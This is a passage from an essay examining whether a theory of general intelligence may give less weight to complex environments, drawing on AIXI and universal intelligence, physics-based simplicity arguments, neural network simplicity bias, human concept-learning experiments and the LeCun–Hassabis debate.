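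Another of their priors makes every policy equally good. For an agent with two buttons and a lifetime of 1,000 steps, the prior comes from a machine whose programs all begin with 1,000 extra bits. Each bit determines whether the machine swaps the buttons at one step. All combinations of these bits have equal weight, so the environment is equally likely to receive either button, whichever one the agent presses. This machine is easier to dismiss, because even its shortest program has more bits than the agent's life has steps.

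These constructions show that a policy's score on the universal intelligence measure can depend heavily on the choice of machine. For any computable policy, including "do nothing", there is a machine on which it scores almost as high as possible. An AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum on another.

Leike and Hutter also examine *Pareto optimality*, a standard that doesn't use weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. They prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If a rival does better in some environment, the two policies must choose differently at some point. Some computable environment leads up to that point, then rewards the first policy's choice forever and gives the rival nothing.

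They conclude that AIXI is not optimal in any meaningful, objective sense, and that its theory of intelligence depends on the choice of machine. Markus Müller tried to find a natural machine by asking how likely machines are to simulate one another, but the probabilities he was looking for don't exist.

There are two partial solutions to the problem of dogmatic priors. The first is to assume that the environment is an ergodic Markov decision process, where no mistake is permanent. An agent that plans far enough ahead will then approach the best possible result even with such a prior. The second is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. BayesExp does this, and on any machine its average performance approaches the best achievable from its current situation. But it takes actions that it expects to be dangerous or to lose a lot of reward, and it can meet this standard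 even after walking into a trap, since little is achievable from there.

### Shortness and weakness

The results so far concern badly chosen languages, so a good language might still measure real simplicity. Bennett (2024) denies this in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, making the stronger claim that without a layer that interprets descriptions, all behaviours are equally complex.

In Bennett's framework, a statement is a set of items from a vocabulary, and fewer items make it simpler. The complexity of a behaviour is the size of the smallest statement that identifies it. The interpreter, such as a computer or a body, supplies the vocabulary. Without an interpreter, nothing makes some behaviours basic and others compound, so every behaviour could have its own one-item name.

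Bennett thinks learners should choose hypotheses by their *weakness*, which is how little they rule out. Formally, the weakness of a statement is the number of statements compatible with it. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (2024) explains the same framework in terms of policies. A policy is a constraint on outputs, and it generalises if it fits a small task and also works on a larger task that contains the small one.

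For example, a new waiter who works only on Mondays sees that nobody ever lights the candles. Both "light no candles" and "light no candles on Mondays" fit what he has seen. The first rule is shorter, but the second is weaker because it leaves the other six days open. If the restaurant invented a single word for the second rule, it would no longer be the longer one, but it would still be weaker, because weakness depends on what a rule allows and not on how it is worded.

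The waiter still doesn't know what to do on Tuesday. The weak rule is right if candles are optional on other days, and the short rule is right if the owner has banned them altogether. Bennett states that no criterion generalises from fewer examples than weakness does, but he assumes that all tasks in the vocabulary are equally likely. This is an assumption about which problems the learner will meet, and the no-free-lunch theorems show that a learner can't derive such an assumption from data alone.

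Weakness also depends partly on language. If one rule permits everything another does and more, it is at least as weak in any vocabulary. But neither "no candles" nor "no flowers" permits everything the other does, so which is weaker depends on the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has ten words for flower arrangements and only "lit" and "unlit" for candles, banning candles leaves more possibilities open. Banning flowers leaves more open if the vocabulary instead distinguishes ten candle arrangements but only whether a table has flowers. Bennett's argument therefore counts against treating length as a fact about behaviour, but it does not supply a measure that avoids the same problem.

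### The information vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity is relative. They note that we can describe any preference as a preference for simplicity, since we can always design a code that gives the shortest names to the hypotheses we favour. They ask which methods a particular learner can obtain, rather than which code is right.

Their example is the text of *Hamlet*, which can be described more briefly to some readers than to others, depending on their resources. Giving someone the whole play takes more than a million bits. A compressed file is shorter, but the reader needs software to open it. A reader with an internet connection needs only a one-line command that downloads the text. For someone who has memorised the play or knows where to find a copy, "Text of Hamlet" is enough, and that takes 112 bits in a standard encoding.

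The sum of those resources is the reader's information vantage point. Ebtekar and colleagues model it as a reference machine together with an *oracle*, here a store of background information that programs can look up. A method is *accessible* if a short program with access to the store can carry it out. "Always predict 1" is accessible because it is simple, and elaborate standard software is accessible because a short command can fetch it. A method that relies on next year's sports results is inaccessible because nobody has those results yet.

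This makes the reference machine less important. If a learner has a more suitable machine, the store already contains that machine's interpreter, and using it takes only the few bits needed to point to it. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that everyone could agree on a minimal machine, perhaps one based on physics, and keep their differences in the store.

A bigger store of information isn't automatically better. Ebtekar and colleagues mention Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary Library of Babel, which contains every possible 410-page book. Owning the library would make no book more accessible, because the directions to a particular book would be about as long as the book itself.

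They can also explain why f(x) = x seemed a better guess than the cubic that agreed with it at 4, 8 and 11. We can easily write a method that picks f(x) = x from f(4) = 4 alone, but no method could pick out the cubic without all three values unless its program already contained equivalent information.

### A claim about the world or about the learner

The vantage point answers part of Hibbard's objection. For a one-bit program to run the environment with the code, the machine must have the code built in. The machine looks rigged because someone who doesn't know the code has no such machine and could describe one only by spelling out the code.

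But the specialist knows the code, so the environment is simple from the specialist's vantage point. The learner and the specialist can disagree about which environments are complex without either being wrong. An examiner comparing them must choose one vantage point for both, and that choice can determine who wins. Ebtekar and colleagues' account doesn't settle which vantage point to use, because it concerns how well a learner does against methods available from its own.

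Choosing a vantage point doesn't imply that environments tend to be simple. Ebtekar and colleagues say that a vantage point limits the methods a learner's rivals can use, but not the environment, parts of which nobody has observed yet. The world may be very complex from every vantage point we have. Their bound on regret guarantees that no accessible method will predict much better than the learner.

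So the defence replaces a claim about the world with a claim about the learner. It gives a learner good reason to try short programs first, because those are the methods it can find, but it doesn't give a theorist any reason to leave out environments with long programs or give them little weight. In the toy example, it supports the learner's way of guessing, but not the weight of 1/1,024 on the environment with the code.

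*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) examines a similar move, from an assumption about nature to one about people. The assumption that nature produces only computable sequences is inductive and hard to evaluate, Sterkenburg argues, and it is more plausible that people can use only computable methods. We could therefore ask for a predictor that succeeds whenever any computable method does, rather than in every possible world. Sterkenburg compares this to Hans Reichenbach's attempt to justify induction by showing that it works if anything does.

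A weighted mixture of all computable predictors comes close to meeting this demand, but it is not itself computable. Sterkenburg explains why with an argument from Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, a program can calculate the probabilities the predictor gives to 0 and 1 at each step and output the less probable symbol, or either one if they are equal. The resulting sequence is computable, and a predictor that runs the program gets every symbol right, but the original predictor never learns the sequence. Therefore no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, and the ideal learner is not among the methods that people can use.

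Ebtekar and colleagues accept this and treat their learner as an ideal with unlimited computing power. They point out that a computer can approximate this ideal well enough to compete with every predictor that is both short and fast, although the extra running time grows exponentially with the length of the predictor's program. The ideal is therefore a reasonable standard for prediction.

Their guarantee is less helpful for action, because it applies to a way of scoring predictions that lets an uncertain learner hedge. They note that it doesn't carry over to settings where the learner must commit to a choice. The agent with the dogmatic prior shows that good predictions aren't enough, because it predicts the left lever's low reward exactly and still never tries the right lever.

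Justifying a limit on the complexity of environments therefore requires evidence that they have short descriptions in some language chosen without knowing what they contain. Hibbard's proposal takes its language from the physical world, so whether it is justified depends on what that world is like.

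## The argument from the structure of the physical world

Physicists can write the known laws of nature on a few pages, and every agent we know of lives under those laws. This suggests an argument for restricting environments:

1. The laws of physics have a short description.
2. An environment governed by those laws is therefore simple.
3. Every agent that could exist faces an environment of this kind.

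If all three premises are true, a theory of general intelligence can safely leave out complex environments, because no agent will ever meet one. The first premise has good support. The second is mostly false if "simple" describes an agent's particular surroundings, and the third supports the argument less than it seems to.

### How short the laws are

In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, Hutter (2009) roughly estimates the complexity of known physics, measured as the length of a program that could simulate the universe. The equations for the standard model of particle physics and the theory of gravity fit on one line, plus about 20 constants that must be measured. Definitions of the symbols and the necessary mathematics bring this to three pages. Hutter thinks a working program would need about ten pages, or 20,000 characters, which is 160,000 bits, and that the shortest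 possible program might be a tenth as long. The rest of physics, chemistry and so on would follow from the same program. He calls these figures a quick guess and admits that the combined theory probably contains contradictions.

At this size, the choice of reference machine hardly affects the estimate, because a 500-bit interpreter adds only about 3% to a 16,000-bit program.

The estimate counts against complexity weighting, however. Even at 16,000 bits, our universe would get a weight of 2^(−16,000), which is less than 10^(−4,800). Almost all the weight would go to much simpler, hypothetical environments. So the physical argument could support a generous complexity bound, but it gives no reason to halve an environment's weight with every extra bit.

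Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, explain how short laws could help a learner. They begin with a puzzle about neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numbers called parameters. A greyscale photograph with a million pixels, each in one of 256 shades, can take 256^1,000,000 forms, a number with about 2.4 million digits. A rule for recognising cats assigns each of these images a probability of showing a cat. Listing these probabilities for an arbitrary rule would take far more numbers than there are atoms in the universe. Yet networks with only thousands or millions of parameters can tell cats from dogs.

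One argument is that networks can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible rules, but these happen to be the rules that suit the tiny fraction of possible data that physics produces. If eight billion people had each seen a thousand new images every second since the big bang, the total would have only 31 digits, which is far smaller than the number of possible images.

The images that occur need to have some structure in common, as well as being rare. A million images chosen at random would also be a tiny fraction of the possibilities, but knowing that an image belonged to this collection would be useful only to someone who had a copy of it. Lin and colleagues trace the structure shared by the images that occur to four features of physics.

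Three properties of physics reduce the number of coefficients a model needs. Its equations rarely multiply more than four quantities together. Things directly affect only what is next to them (*locality*), and the same laws hold in different places and at different times (*symmetry*). Lin and colleagues illustrate the reduction with a microphone that records air pressure at a series of moments. With 1,000 moments, a model in which quantities interact only in pairs has 501,501 coefficients. If only neighbouring moments interact, 2,000 remain by their count, and if the same rule also applies at every moment, three remain. The same constraints leave the standard model with 32 constants, slightly more than Hutter counts.

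The fourth feature is *hierarchy*: complicated things often arise through a series of simple steps. About ten numbers describe the early universe as a whole. They determine the statistics of its density, which take about 10,000 numbers to record, and these determine the pattern of the oldest light in the sky, which takes about 100 million. Radio noise from our galaxy then mixes with this light, and a satellite measuring the mixture records about a trillion numbers. Each step has a short description, so the whole chain does too. A photograph of a cat also arises in steps, starting with the choice of animal, then its colour and posture, and then the optics of the camera.

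*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences*, a 1960 essay by the physicist Eugene Wigner, treats the success of short mathematical laws as a mystery. One of his examples is Newton's law of gravitation. Newton could check it only to within about 4%, but it later proved accurate to less than a ten-thousandth of a percent.

One objection is that we know simple laws because those are the ones we can find. If nature also followed laws that took a billion pages to write down, physicists wouldn't have discovered them, and the textbooks would look the same as they do now. This objection applies to part of Lin and colleagues' argument. They explain the simple equations partly by the fact that physicists can sometimes treat a phenomenon as a small disturbance of something they already understand. A simple approximation then works well even if the exact law is complicated.

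But the objection doesn't explain why the short laws cover so much. Hutter credits the standard model with describing every known phenomenon that doesn't involve gravity. Even if that slightly overstates its reach, few observations are left for undiscovered long laws to explain. Newton's law is also hard to dismiss as a product of selective searching, because he chose it long before anyone could confirm it so precisely. When better measurements revealed small errors, Einstein replaced it with another law that fits on one line.

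The objection is stronger when applied to what the laws of physics leave out. Wigner stressed that laws of nature are conditional. We can use them to predict what will follow from a given state of affairs, but they don't specify what that state is.

### From the laws to an agent's surroundings

A program for an agent's environment must therefore contain more than laws. According to Hutter, a complete description needs the initial conditions, the laws by which they develop, the outcomes of chance events, and the observer's location. He adds the observer's powers of perception, since two observers in the same place may notice different things.

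Hutter uses an absurd theory to show why location matters. The theory is a very short program that prints the whole numbers in binary, one after another: 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on. The resulting sequence contains every finite string of zeros and ones, including a perfect digital record of our universe. If only the program's length counted, this theory would rank above every theory in physics. But it predicts nothing until someone specifies our location in the sequence, which takes about as many bits as the record itself. Hutter therefore compares theories by their total length, including the location.

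Under ordinary physical laws, specifying a location takes very few bits. A program that simulates the universe can number the stars in order of their birth. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10^22 stars have existed, so 75 bits are enough to pick out the Sun. Another 3 bits pick out the Earth from eight planets, and 33 pick out one person from seven billion.

Chance events take many more bits to record, because each event with two equally likely outcomes requires one bit. Hutter says that if quantum events are truly random, recording them adds "huge additive constants" to otherwise elegant theories.

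These bits count towards an environment's complexity only if the events happened before the agent arrived. Legg and Hutter measure the complexity of the probability rule, so future coin tosses add nothing. But past events have shaped the agent's surroundings, and they affect what its actions will do. Suppose a town has given each of its 10,000 households a random seven-digit phone number. Each number takes about 23 bits, so the phone book takes about 230,000, which is more than Hutter's estimate for the laws of physics. If an agent's task is to reach residents by phone, the rule for its environment has to include the phone book. Coastlines, genomes and vocabularies are also largely records of past accidents, and many of them are much longer.

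A theorist could shorten the rule by starting the description before the town assigned the numbers, since "each household gets a random number" takes very few bits. The agent's experience is the same under both rules, but its regret differs because only the long rule gives it a competitor that already knows the numbers, as with the coin and the patternless table.

The second premise is therefore true only if the description does not specify past accidents. A complexity bound of 100,000 bits could include the town described this way, as a single environment that averages over some 10^70,000 possible phone books. But every actual town has one particular phone book, and the bound would exclude nearly all the environments in which the town has a particular one.

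### A simple universe with complicated parts

Tegmark (1996), in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?*, argues that the universe as a whole may be extremely simple even though its parts are complicated. Similarly, the sequence of all binary numbers is much easier to describe than most of the long strings in it.

Tegmark assumes that the early universe was nearly uniform and easy to describe. Quantum mechanics rules out perfect uniformity, so the early universe was in a *superposition*, a combination of many slightly different arrangements of matter. Gravity then magnified the differences, since places with a little more matter attracted still more of it. By now, the arrangements differ enormously. For example, the Earth formed here in one and a metre further north in another.

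He also assumes that the basic equation of quantum mechanics always holds. All these arrangements then remain part of the universe's overall quantum state, or *wavefunction*. Since the initial state and the equation determine the wavefunction, describing it takes hardly more information today than at the beginning. But large objects constantly interact with their surroundings, so an observer inside the universe can see only one arrangement. That arrangement looks irregular and takes a great deal of information to describe.

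In Tegmark's example, a physicist called Angélica measures the spins of many silver atoms. Each spin is equally likely to be up or down, and she writes a 1 or a 0 for each result. The wavefunction then includes every possible list, each with an Angélica who wrote it, and remains as simple as before. But each Angélica sees a long list of apparently random digits.

Tegmark's argument only works if the wavefunction never collapses, meaning that a measurement never picks out one result and eliminates the others. If it does collapse, each spin measurement adds a bit of information to the universe, and Tegmark accepts that his argument then fails. *Is the Universe Really So Simple?* raises other physical objections, including the evaporation of black holes. The argument also assumes that the universe began in a simple state, which Tegmark hopes observations of the early universe may eventually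 test.

For an agent inside the universe, it makes little difference whether the wavefunction collapses. Suppose Angélica uses her list as the combination of a safe. If the wavefunction collapses, the combination records chance outcomes. If it doesn't, the combination identifies which of the many arrangements the agent is in, so it is part of the agent's location. Either way, a program for the environment with this particular safe has to include the combination. Hutter's 111 bits specify a person's place among stars, planets and people, but not among alternative histories.

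So even if Tegmark's argument is correct, it doesn't support the second premise. He argues that the whole wavefunction is simple, but no agent ever faces all of it, and he expects observers to perceive the universe as more complicated than it is. Similarly, Lin and colleagues warn that data from a very simple law generally become complicated when some of the variables are missing. An agent that sees only part of the world is always missing some of them.

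However, some of the structure survives at the scale of an agent. If physicists group the atoms of a magnet into blocks and treat each block as a unit, the blocks still interact almost entirely with their neighbours. The town's phone numbers are random, but all its phones work the same way, and calling one household doesn't change another's number. A town a hundred times larger would still have these features, although its phone book would be more than a hundred times longer. Physics therefore supports structural conditions, such as locality and uniform rules, better than it supports a limit on description length. Even where the complete rule is short, its output may be unpredictable in practice.

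### Whether agents need an orderly world

Taken literally, the third premise is true of every agent in our universe, since they all live under the same laws. But those laws allow people to build very complex environments. An examiner could toss a coin a million times, record the results and test an agent against them. The answer key would almost certainly take about a million bits to describe, and only storage space limits how long it could be. Lin and colleagues note that cryptographers deliberately produce patterns that look random so that nobody can find structure in them.

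A stronger version of the premise is that agents can exist only in a world with some regularities. An agent has to remember what it has observed and act on it, so at least some of its parts must stay in the same state from one moment to the next. If each moment were independent of the last, no memory would survive and no action would have a reliable effect.

An agent may not need much order in its environment, though. Hutter mentions Boltzmann brains, observers that form by chance in a sufficiently large random universe. Such an observer might exist for a moment with no order around it. Even an agent that lives for decades needs order only in its body and in whatever keeps it alive. For example, a person can survive next to a safe with a random combination.

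If agents do need plenty of order, however, this would help to explain why those that favour simple hypotheses have done well, because a world where simple hypotheses always failed would contain no agents. Ebtekar and colleagues offer the same type of explanation when they suggest that evolution started from a helpful chemical bias. But an explanation of past success doesn't give an agent a reason to rely on simple hypotheses in future. A universe could be exactly like ours until midnight and then dissolve into noise. Before midnight it would contain the same agents as ours, with the same memories, so the existence of these agents is no evidence that they aren't in such a universe.

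Hutter justifies assuming simple environments without appealing to the needs of agents. He assumes that every computable universe exists, and that ours is equally likely to come from any program of up to L bits, where L is very large. Adding meaningless bits to the end of a program doesn't change what it does. A program of l bits has about 2^(L−l) padded versions within the limit, so shorter programs have more of them. Suppose the shortest program that fits our past and continues normally has 16,000 bits, and the shortest one that fits our past but turns to noise at midnight has 16,020. The normal universe then has about a million (2^20) times as many versions. By this reasoning, we are most likely in the simplest universe that fits our observations.

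Hutter points out that his assumption isn't biased towards short programs, since most programs within the limit are almost L bits long. But the argument still depends on treating programs, rather than histories, as equally likely. If all possible histories were equally likely, past order would be no evidence of future order, as the counting argument showed. Hutter thinks that assuming the world has some structure is at least as safe as assuming that classical logic applies to it. Perhaps it is, but the physical argument was supposed to derive this structure from what we know about the world.

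A theorist, unlike an agent, may want to describe only agents that could exist. It is then reasonable to leave out worlds where no agent could exist. This would exclude worlds of pure noise, but not the safe, the phone book or the examiner's answer key.

### How far real data can be compressed

Data from the world provide another test of the second premise. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, used a standard program, bzip2, to compress a large collection of Amazon reviews and a collection of speech recordings, then shuffled the data and compressed them again. All the compressed sizes include the decompression program.

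| Data set | Compressed size | Compressed size after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews (text) | 393.2 MB | 836.7 MB |
| LibriSpeech (audio) | 8.36 GB | 9.69 GB |

The order of the data accounts for the difference, reducing the compressed size of the reviews by 53% and that of the recordings by 14%. If every bit of the text were random, the probability of compressing it this far would be less than 1 in 10^1,292,913,987.

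This rules out the uniform average over all possible data that the no-free-lunch theorems use. But the data are simple only compared with random noise. The compressed reviews still take up more than three billion bits, about 20,000 times Hutter's estimate for the laws of physics. A better compressor would reduce this, so the figure is only an upper limit on K. The figure is also for a history, which may be much more complex than the rule that produced it.

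Goldblum and colleagues also looked at labels, which are closer to what a learner has to predict, and asked how many bits it takes to send them to someone who already has the inputs. With ten equally common labels, a plain list takes 3.3 bits per label. A trained network can shorten the list, because a label takes only one bit if the network gives it a probability of one half. The sender also has to describe the network, but only once, so the more labels there are, the fewer bits this adds per label. The total was well below the length of a plain list for most of the tabular data sets they tried and for two standard image data sets.

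### Learners that prefer simple functions

The length of a network's description also limits how badly it can do on new data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where n is the number of training examples and K is the length in bits of a self-contained description of the trained network. If a network takes 2,000 bits to describe and has seen 50,000 examples, its error on new data will exceed its training error by at most 12 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If it takes 50,000 bits, the limit is 59 points, which is almost useless.

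Goldblum and colleagues used this to study networks designed for images. They gave the networks tables on subjects such as flight delays, turning each entry into a pixel. The networks did well even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated, which should have made their specialised design a handicap. The limit on their error calculated from their compressed size was also close to their actual error. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a general preference for simple functions explains almost all of the networks' success.

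Language models have a similar preference. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15, and measured each sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that produces it. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probability to sequences with longer formulas. Its largest version, with 175 billion parameters, favoured simple sequences more than a much smaller version did. Training cannot be the only cause, because untrained versions of the earlier model GPT-2, with random parameters, also favoured repetitive sequences, though less strongly than trained versions did.

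These experiments don't show what would happen if the preference were weaker. Mingard, Rees and colleagues varied its strength in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). A 2023 preprint, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, describes how they trained networks on functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return yes or no. There are 128 possible inputs and 2^128 such functions. The networks learned the answers for 64 inputs and had to predict the other 64, so 2^64 functions fit the training data perfectly. K can't be computed, so the researchers measured each function's complexity with a standard compression method.

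They weakened the networks' preference for simple functions by spreading the initial random parameters more widely. For each function to be learned, they trained networks from 1,000 random starting points. The networks with the stronger preference made far fewer errors on simple functions, but both kinds did poorly on very complex ones. A learner that picked at random from the functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

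Even with the weaker preference, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so complex functions still dominated. The strong preference almost exactly cancelled this growth, so the networks started with a similar probability of producing a function at each level of complexity.

In another test, Mingard and colleagues limited the complexity of the functions that a learner could choose. When the limit was below the complexity of the correct function, the learner usually couldn't fit the training data. It did best when the two were equal. Raising the limit above that point made the random learner steadily worse but hardly affected the networks with the strong preference. So a learner that already prefers simple functions gains little from a limit and can lose a lot if the limit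 is too low.

### What the success of these learners implies

If learners with a strong preference for simplicity do well on simple functions and badly on complex ones, their success on real data is evidence that the functions underlying that data are fairly simple. But this is only indirect evidence about environments.

The functions that networks learn cover only a small part of an environment. Goldblum and colleagues measured how many bits are needed to specify the labels once the inputs are known. The rule for telling a cat from a dog may be short even if a full description of the animals and their surroundings would be extremely long.

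A network may also succeed without finding the real rule. If every cow in a collection of photographs is standing on grass and none of the other animals are, the network can identify cows by the green background. This will work on other photographs from the same collection but fail on a cow at the beach. The mathematical limit on errors doesn't prevent this, because it assumes that new data come from the same source as the training data. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to problems that engineers have failed to solve for decades, because such solutions probably depend on superficial features.

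Simplicity for a network also differs from simplicity as measured by K. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, cannot carry out many simple algorithms because they do only a limited amount of computation for each input. They can fail at problems with a short recursive rule, in which a procedure repeatedly applies itself. Their success may depend on the kinds of structure that Lin and colleagues describe, or on statistical regularities in the data. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* takes the second view and argues that the important question is how networks find the functions that work, rather than how few such functions there are.

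Finally, people choose which problems to study. They collect data where they already suspect a pattern, and they tend to abandon problems on which no method makes progress. Lin and colleagues make their claim about "the data sets we care about", which are not a random sample of what the world contains. We would expect these problems to be fairly simple if our surroundings were simple, but also if our surroundings were complex and people could work only on the simple parts.

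## The argument from human cognition

People are the standard example of general intelligence, and they seem to cope only with environments that have some structure. Nobody can predict the next digit in a random series, and hardly anyone could memorise a million of them. If the one clear case of general intelligence fails without structure, perhaps a theory of general intelligence can leave out environments that have none.

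This argument needs no assumptions about physics. It depends on whether people fail in environments that have no simple description, and on whether a theory of general intelligence may adopt human limits.

### How hard people find complex rules

Psychologists have tested people on rules of known complexity. Feldman, in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), asked people to learn imaginary species of amoeba. The amoebas differed in the shape, size, shading and number of their nuclei, and each feature had two possible values. A screen showed every possible amoeba for 10 to 20 seconds, with members of the species in the top half and the rest in the bottom half. The amoebas then reappeared one at a time in random order, and the subject pressed a button to say whether each was a member.

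Feldman measured a rule's complexity as the number of times features are mentioned in the shortest equivalent logical formula that uses only "and", "or" and "not". "Large and dark, or large and light" mentions features four times but means "large", so its complexity is 1. "Large and dark, or small and light" has no shorter equivalent, so its complexity is 4.

He began with a classic experiment by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins on rules that use three features to pick out four of the eight possible objects. All such rules fall into six types. People found type I easiest, then type II, then types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and finally type VI. The table gives an example of each type, for nuclei that are large or small, dark or light, and round or oval.

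| Type | Members of the species | Feldman's complexity |
|---|---|---|
| I | Small | 1 |
| II | Large and dark, or small and light | 4 |
| III | Small but not both dark and round, or large, light and round | 6 |
| IV | Small but not both dark and round, or large, light and oval | 6 |
| V | Small but not both dark and round, or large, dark and round | 6 |
| VI | None or exactly two of large, dark and round | 10 |

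Feldman's figures match the order of difficulty exactly, but some of them are too high, and the match is no longer exact once they are corrected. Finding the shortest formula is intractable in general, so he used approximate methods, which missed some shorter formulas. "Oval and small, or round and light" picks out the same four amoebas as the type III rule in the table. Its complexity is 4, the same as type II, although people find type III harder. Type IV also has a shorter formula, with a complexity of 5. With these corrections, type I is still the simplest and type VI the most complex.

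Feldman then tested 215 people on 41 types of rule, with three or four features and two to four members. He ran most of them in two versions, calling either the smaller or the larger group of amoebas the species. People did worse as complexity rose, and better when the species was the smaller group. Together, the two factors explained about half the variation in performance across the 76 versions.

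People learn the rule "large and dark" more easily than "large or dark", although both have a complexity of 2. Feldman points out that the "and" rule describes one combination in four and the "or" rule describes three, so the size of the species may also explain this difference. Psychologists had previously taken the difference as a sign that logical length matters little.

Later work supports the general trend. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, tested regular and irregular categories that varied along two dimensions, and found that description length accounted well for people's performance. Feldman's 2003 review, *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning*, concludes that people's ability to learn a concept depends heavily on its complexity, and notes that most theories of the time explained concept learning by memory for examples and gave simplicity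 little role. Feldman co-wrote the first paper and wrote the second, so neither is an independent check.

We can infer less about environments from these results than it might seem. Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called Feldman's finding important but asked how far it extends beyond such logical rules. The rules are also tiny. Four features allow only 16 different amoebas, so a list of 16 yes-or-no answers specifies any rule. Even the hardest rule takes only about 16 bits, plus a fixed program for reading the list, so it would fall within any reasonable complexity bound. The subjects had at most 20 seconds to study, and with an hour most people could presumably have memorized any of the rules. Feldman found that difficulty rises with complexity, but he didn't find a level at which people fail.

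A rule's complexity also depends on the language used to state it. The type VI rule would mention each feature only once in a logic with a symbol for "an even number of", which would reduce its complexity from 10 to 3. People still find it the hardest of the six, so the experiment partly measures which descriptions come naturally to humans. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) explain that this research measured a concept's complexity by how it combines simple perceptual features. A species with different senses might start from different features and find different rules easy.

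### Simplicity as a principle of cognition

In *Simplicity* (2003), Chater and Vitányi suggest that perception, language learning and reasoning may all work by looking for the shortest description of the data.

Suppose someone sees a small elliptical image. It could come from a small ellipse facing them or a much larger one tilted sharply away. The two shapes are equally complex, but people see the one that faces them. Chater and Vitányi's explanation is that the tilted ellipse produces the right image only at a very precise angle, which takes extra bits to specify. Similarly, a straight line could be an irregular curve seen exactly edge-on, but nobody sees it that way.

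They also cite evidence that people detect simple patterns in noise more easily than complex ones, and remember things better when they find more structure in them. The physiology of early vision seems adapted to compressing its input. But there is evidence that the brain uses highly redundant codes, which we would not expect if it only sought short descriptions.

Chater and Vitányi acknowledge two obstacles to testing the principle. First, its predictions depend on how the mind represents things, which is very controversial. Second, people might prefer the simplest pattern they can find but fail to find the simplest one there is. For example, anyone who came across the digits of π starting at the ten-thousandth place would take them for noise. So when people do badly in an environment, it may have no short description, or it may have one that they missed.

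Even if the principle correctly describes how people learn, a theorist who wants to exclude complex environments still needs to explain why failures in them don't count.

### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, two leading AI researchers argued in public about whether human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). He thinks humans are highly specialised and only appear general to themselves.

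LeCun supported this by estimating what fraction of possible visual functions the brain can represent. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each one is either active or inactive, a visual task such as spotting a cat is a function that answers yes or no to every pattern of a million bits. There are 2^1,000,000 patterns and therefore 2^(2^1,000,000) functions. LeCun assumes the brain can store at most 3.2 × 10^15 bits, enough for a 32-bit number at each of 100 trillion connections between neurons. It can therefore represent at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) functions, a negligible fraction of the total.

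Yann LeCun makes a version of the same argument in an earlier interview on The AI Podcast. He says people feel that their intelligence is general because they can't imagine the tasks that are beyond them. His example is a gas. We can measure its pressure and temperature, but we treat nearly everything else about its molecules as random and call it heat. Their motion might have a strong structure that human brains aren't built to perceive.

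Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, as the no-free-lunch theorems imply. But he argued that a general architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He considers brains to be approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that has unlimited memory and can run any program.

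They also disagreed about chess. LeCun said people are terrible at it because they don't have enough memory to search through the possible moves. Hassabis was more impressed that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess, along with science and the 747.

LeCun and three other researchers gave a longer answer in February 2026, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny confusing universal intelligence with general intelligence. They take universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in every computable environment, and Hassabis's general intelligence to mean adapting to any computable task given time and resources. In their view, humans can do neither. They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing machines, but say it would make no practical difference if they were, because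 people with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

They also accuse their opponents of circular reasoning, because people define generality by what humans can do and then praise humans for being general. Magnus Carlsen, for example, looks brilliant at chess only compared with other people, since it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays much better.

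### What the count rules out

LeCun's arithmetic is right, but it isn't specific to humans. With n fibres there are 2^(2^n) possible functions, and a memory needs 2^n bits to be able to represent all of them. LeCun's figure for the brain is enough for 51 fibres. A computer that stored one bit on each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe would have enough for 265. No physical system could have enough for a million, so every agent is specialised in this sense, simply because it is finite.

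LeCun's count doesn't refute Hassabis's claim, because Hassabis allows as much memory as necessary. Each of LeCun's functions is a finite list of answers, so each is computable, and a large enough machine could store any of them. But to learn an arbitrary function, the machine would have to see the answers for all 2^1,000,000 patterns, because the answers seen so far give no information about the rest.

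Hassabis's claim is also too strong if "learning" means discovering a rule from observations. By Putnam's argument, every computable predictor fails to learn some computable sequence, even with unlimited time and memory. A Turing machine can run any program it is given, but that doesn't mean it can work out every program from data.

Goldfeder and colleagues also overreach when they reject Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as infeasible. They argue that no finite system could be highly capable in all computable environments, because dividing finite energy among infinitely many tasks leaves none for each. But an agent could spend half its energy on one task, a quarter on the next, and so on. The weights in the universal intelligence measure, whatever their faults, shrink in a similar way, so a finite agent can still score highly.

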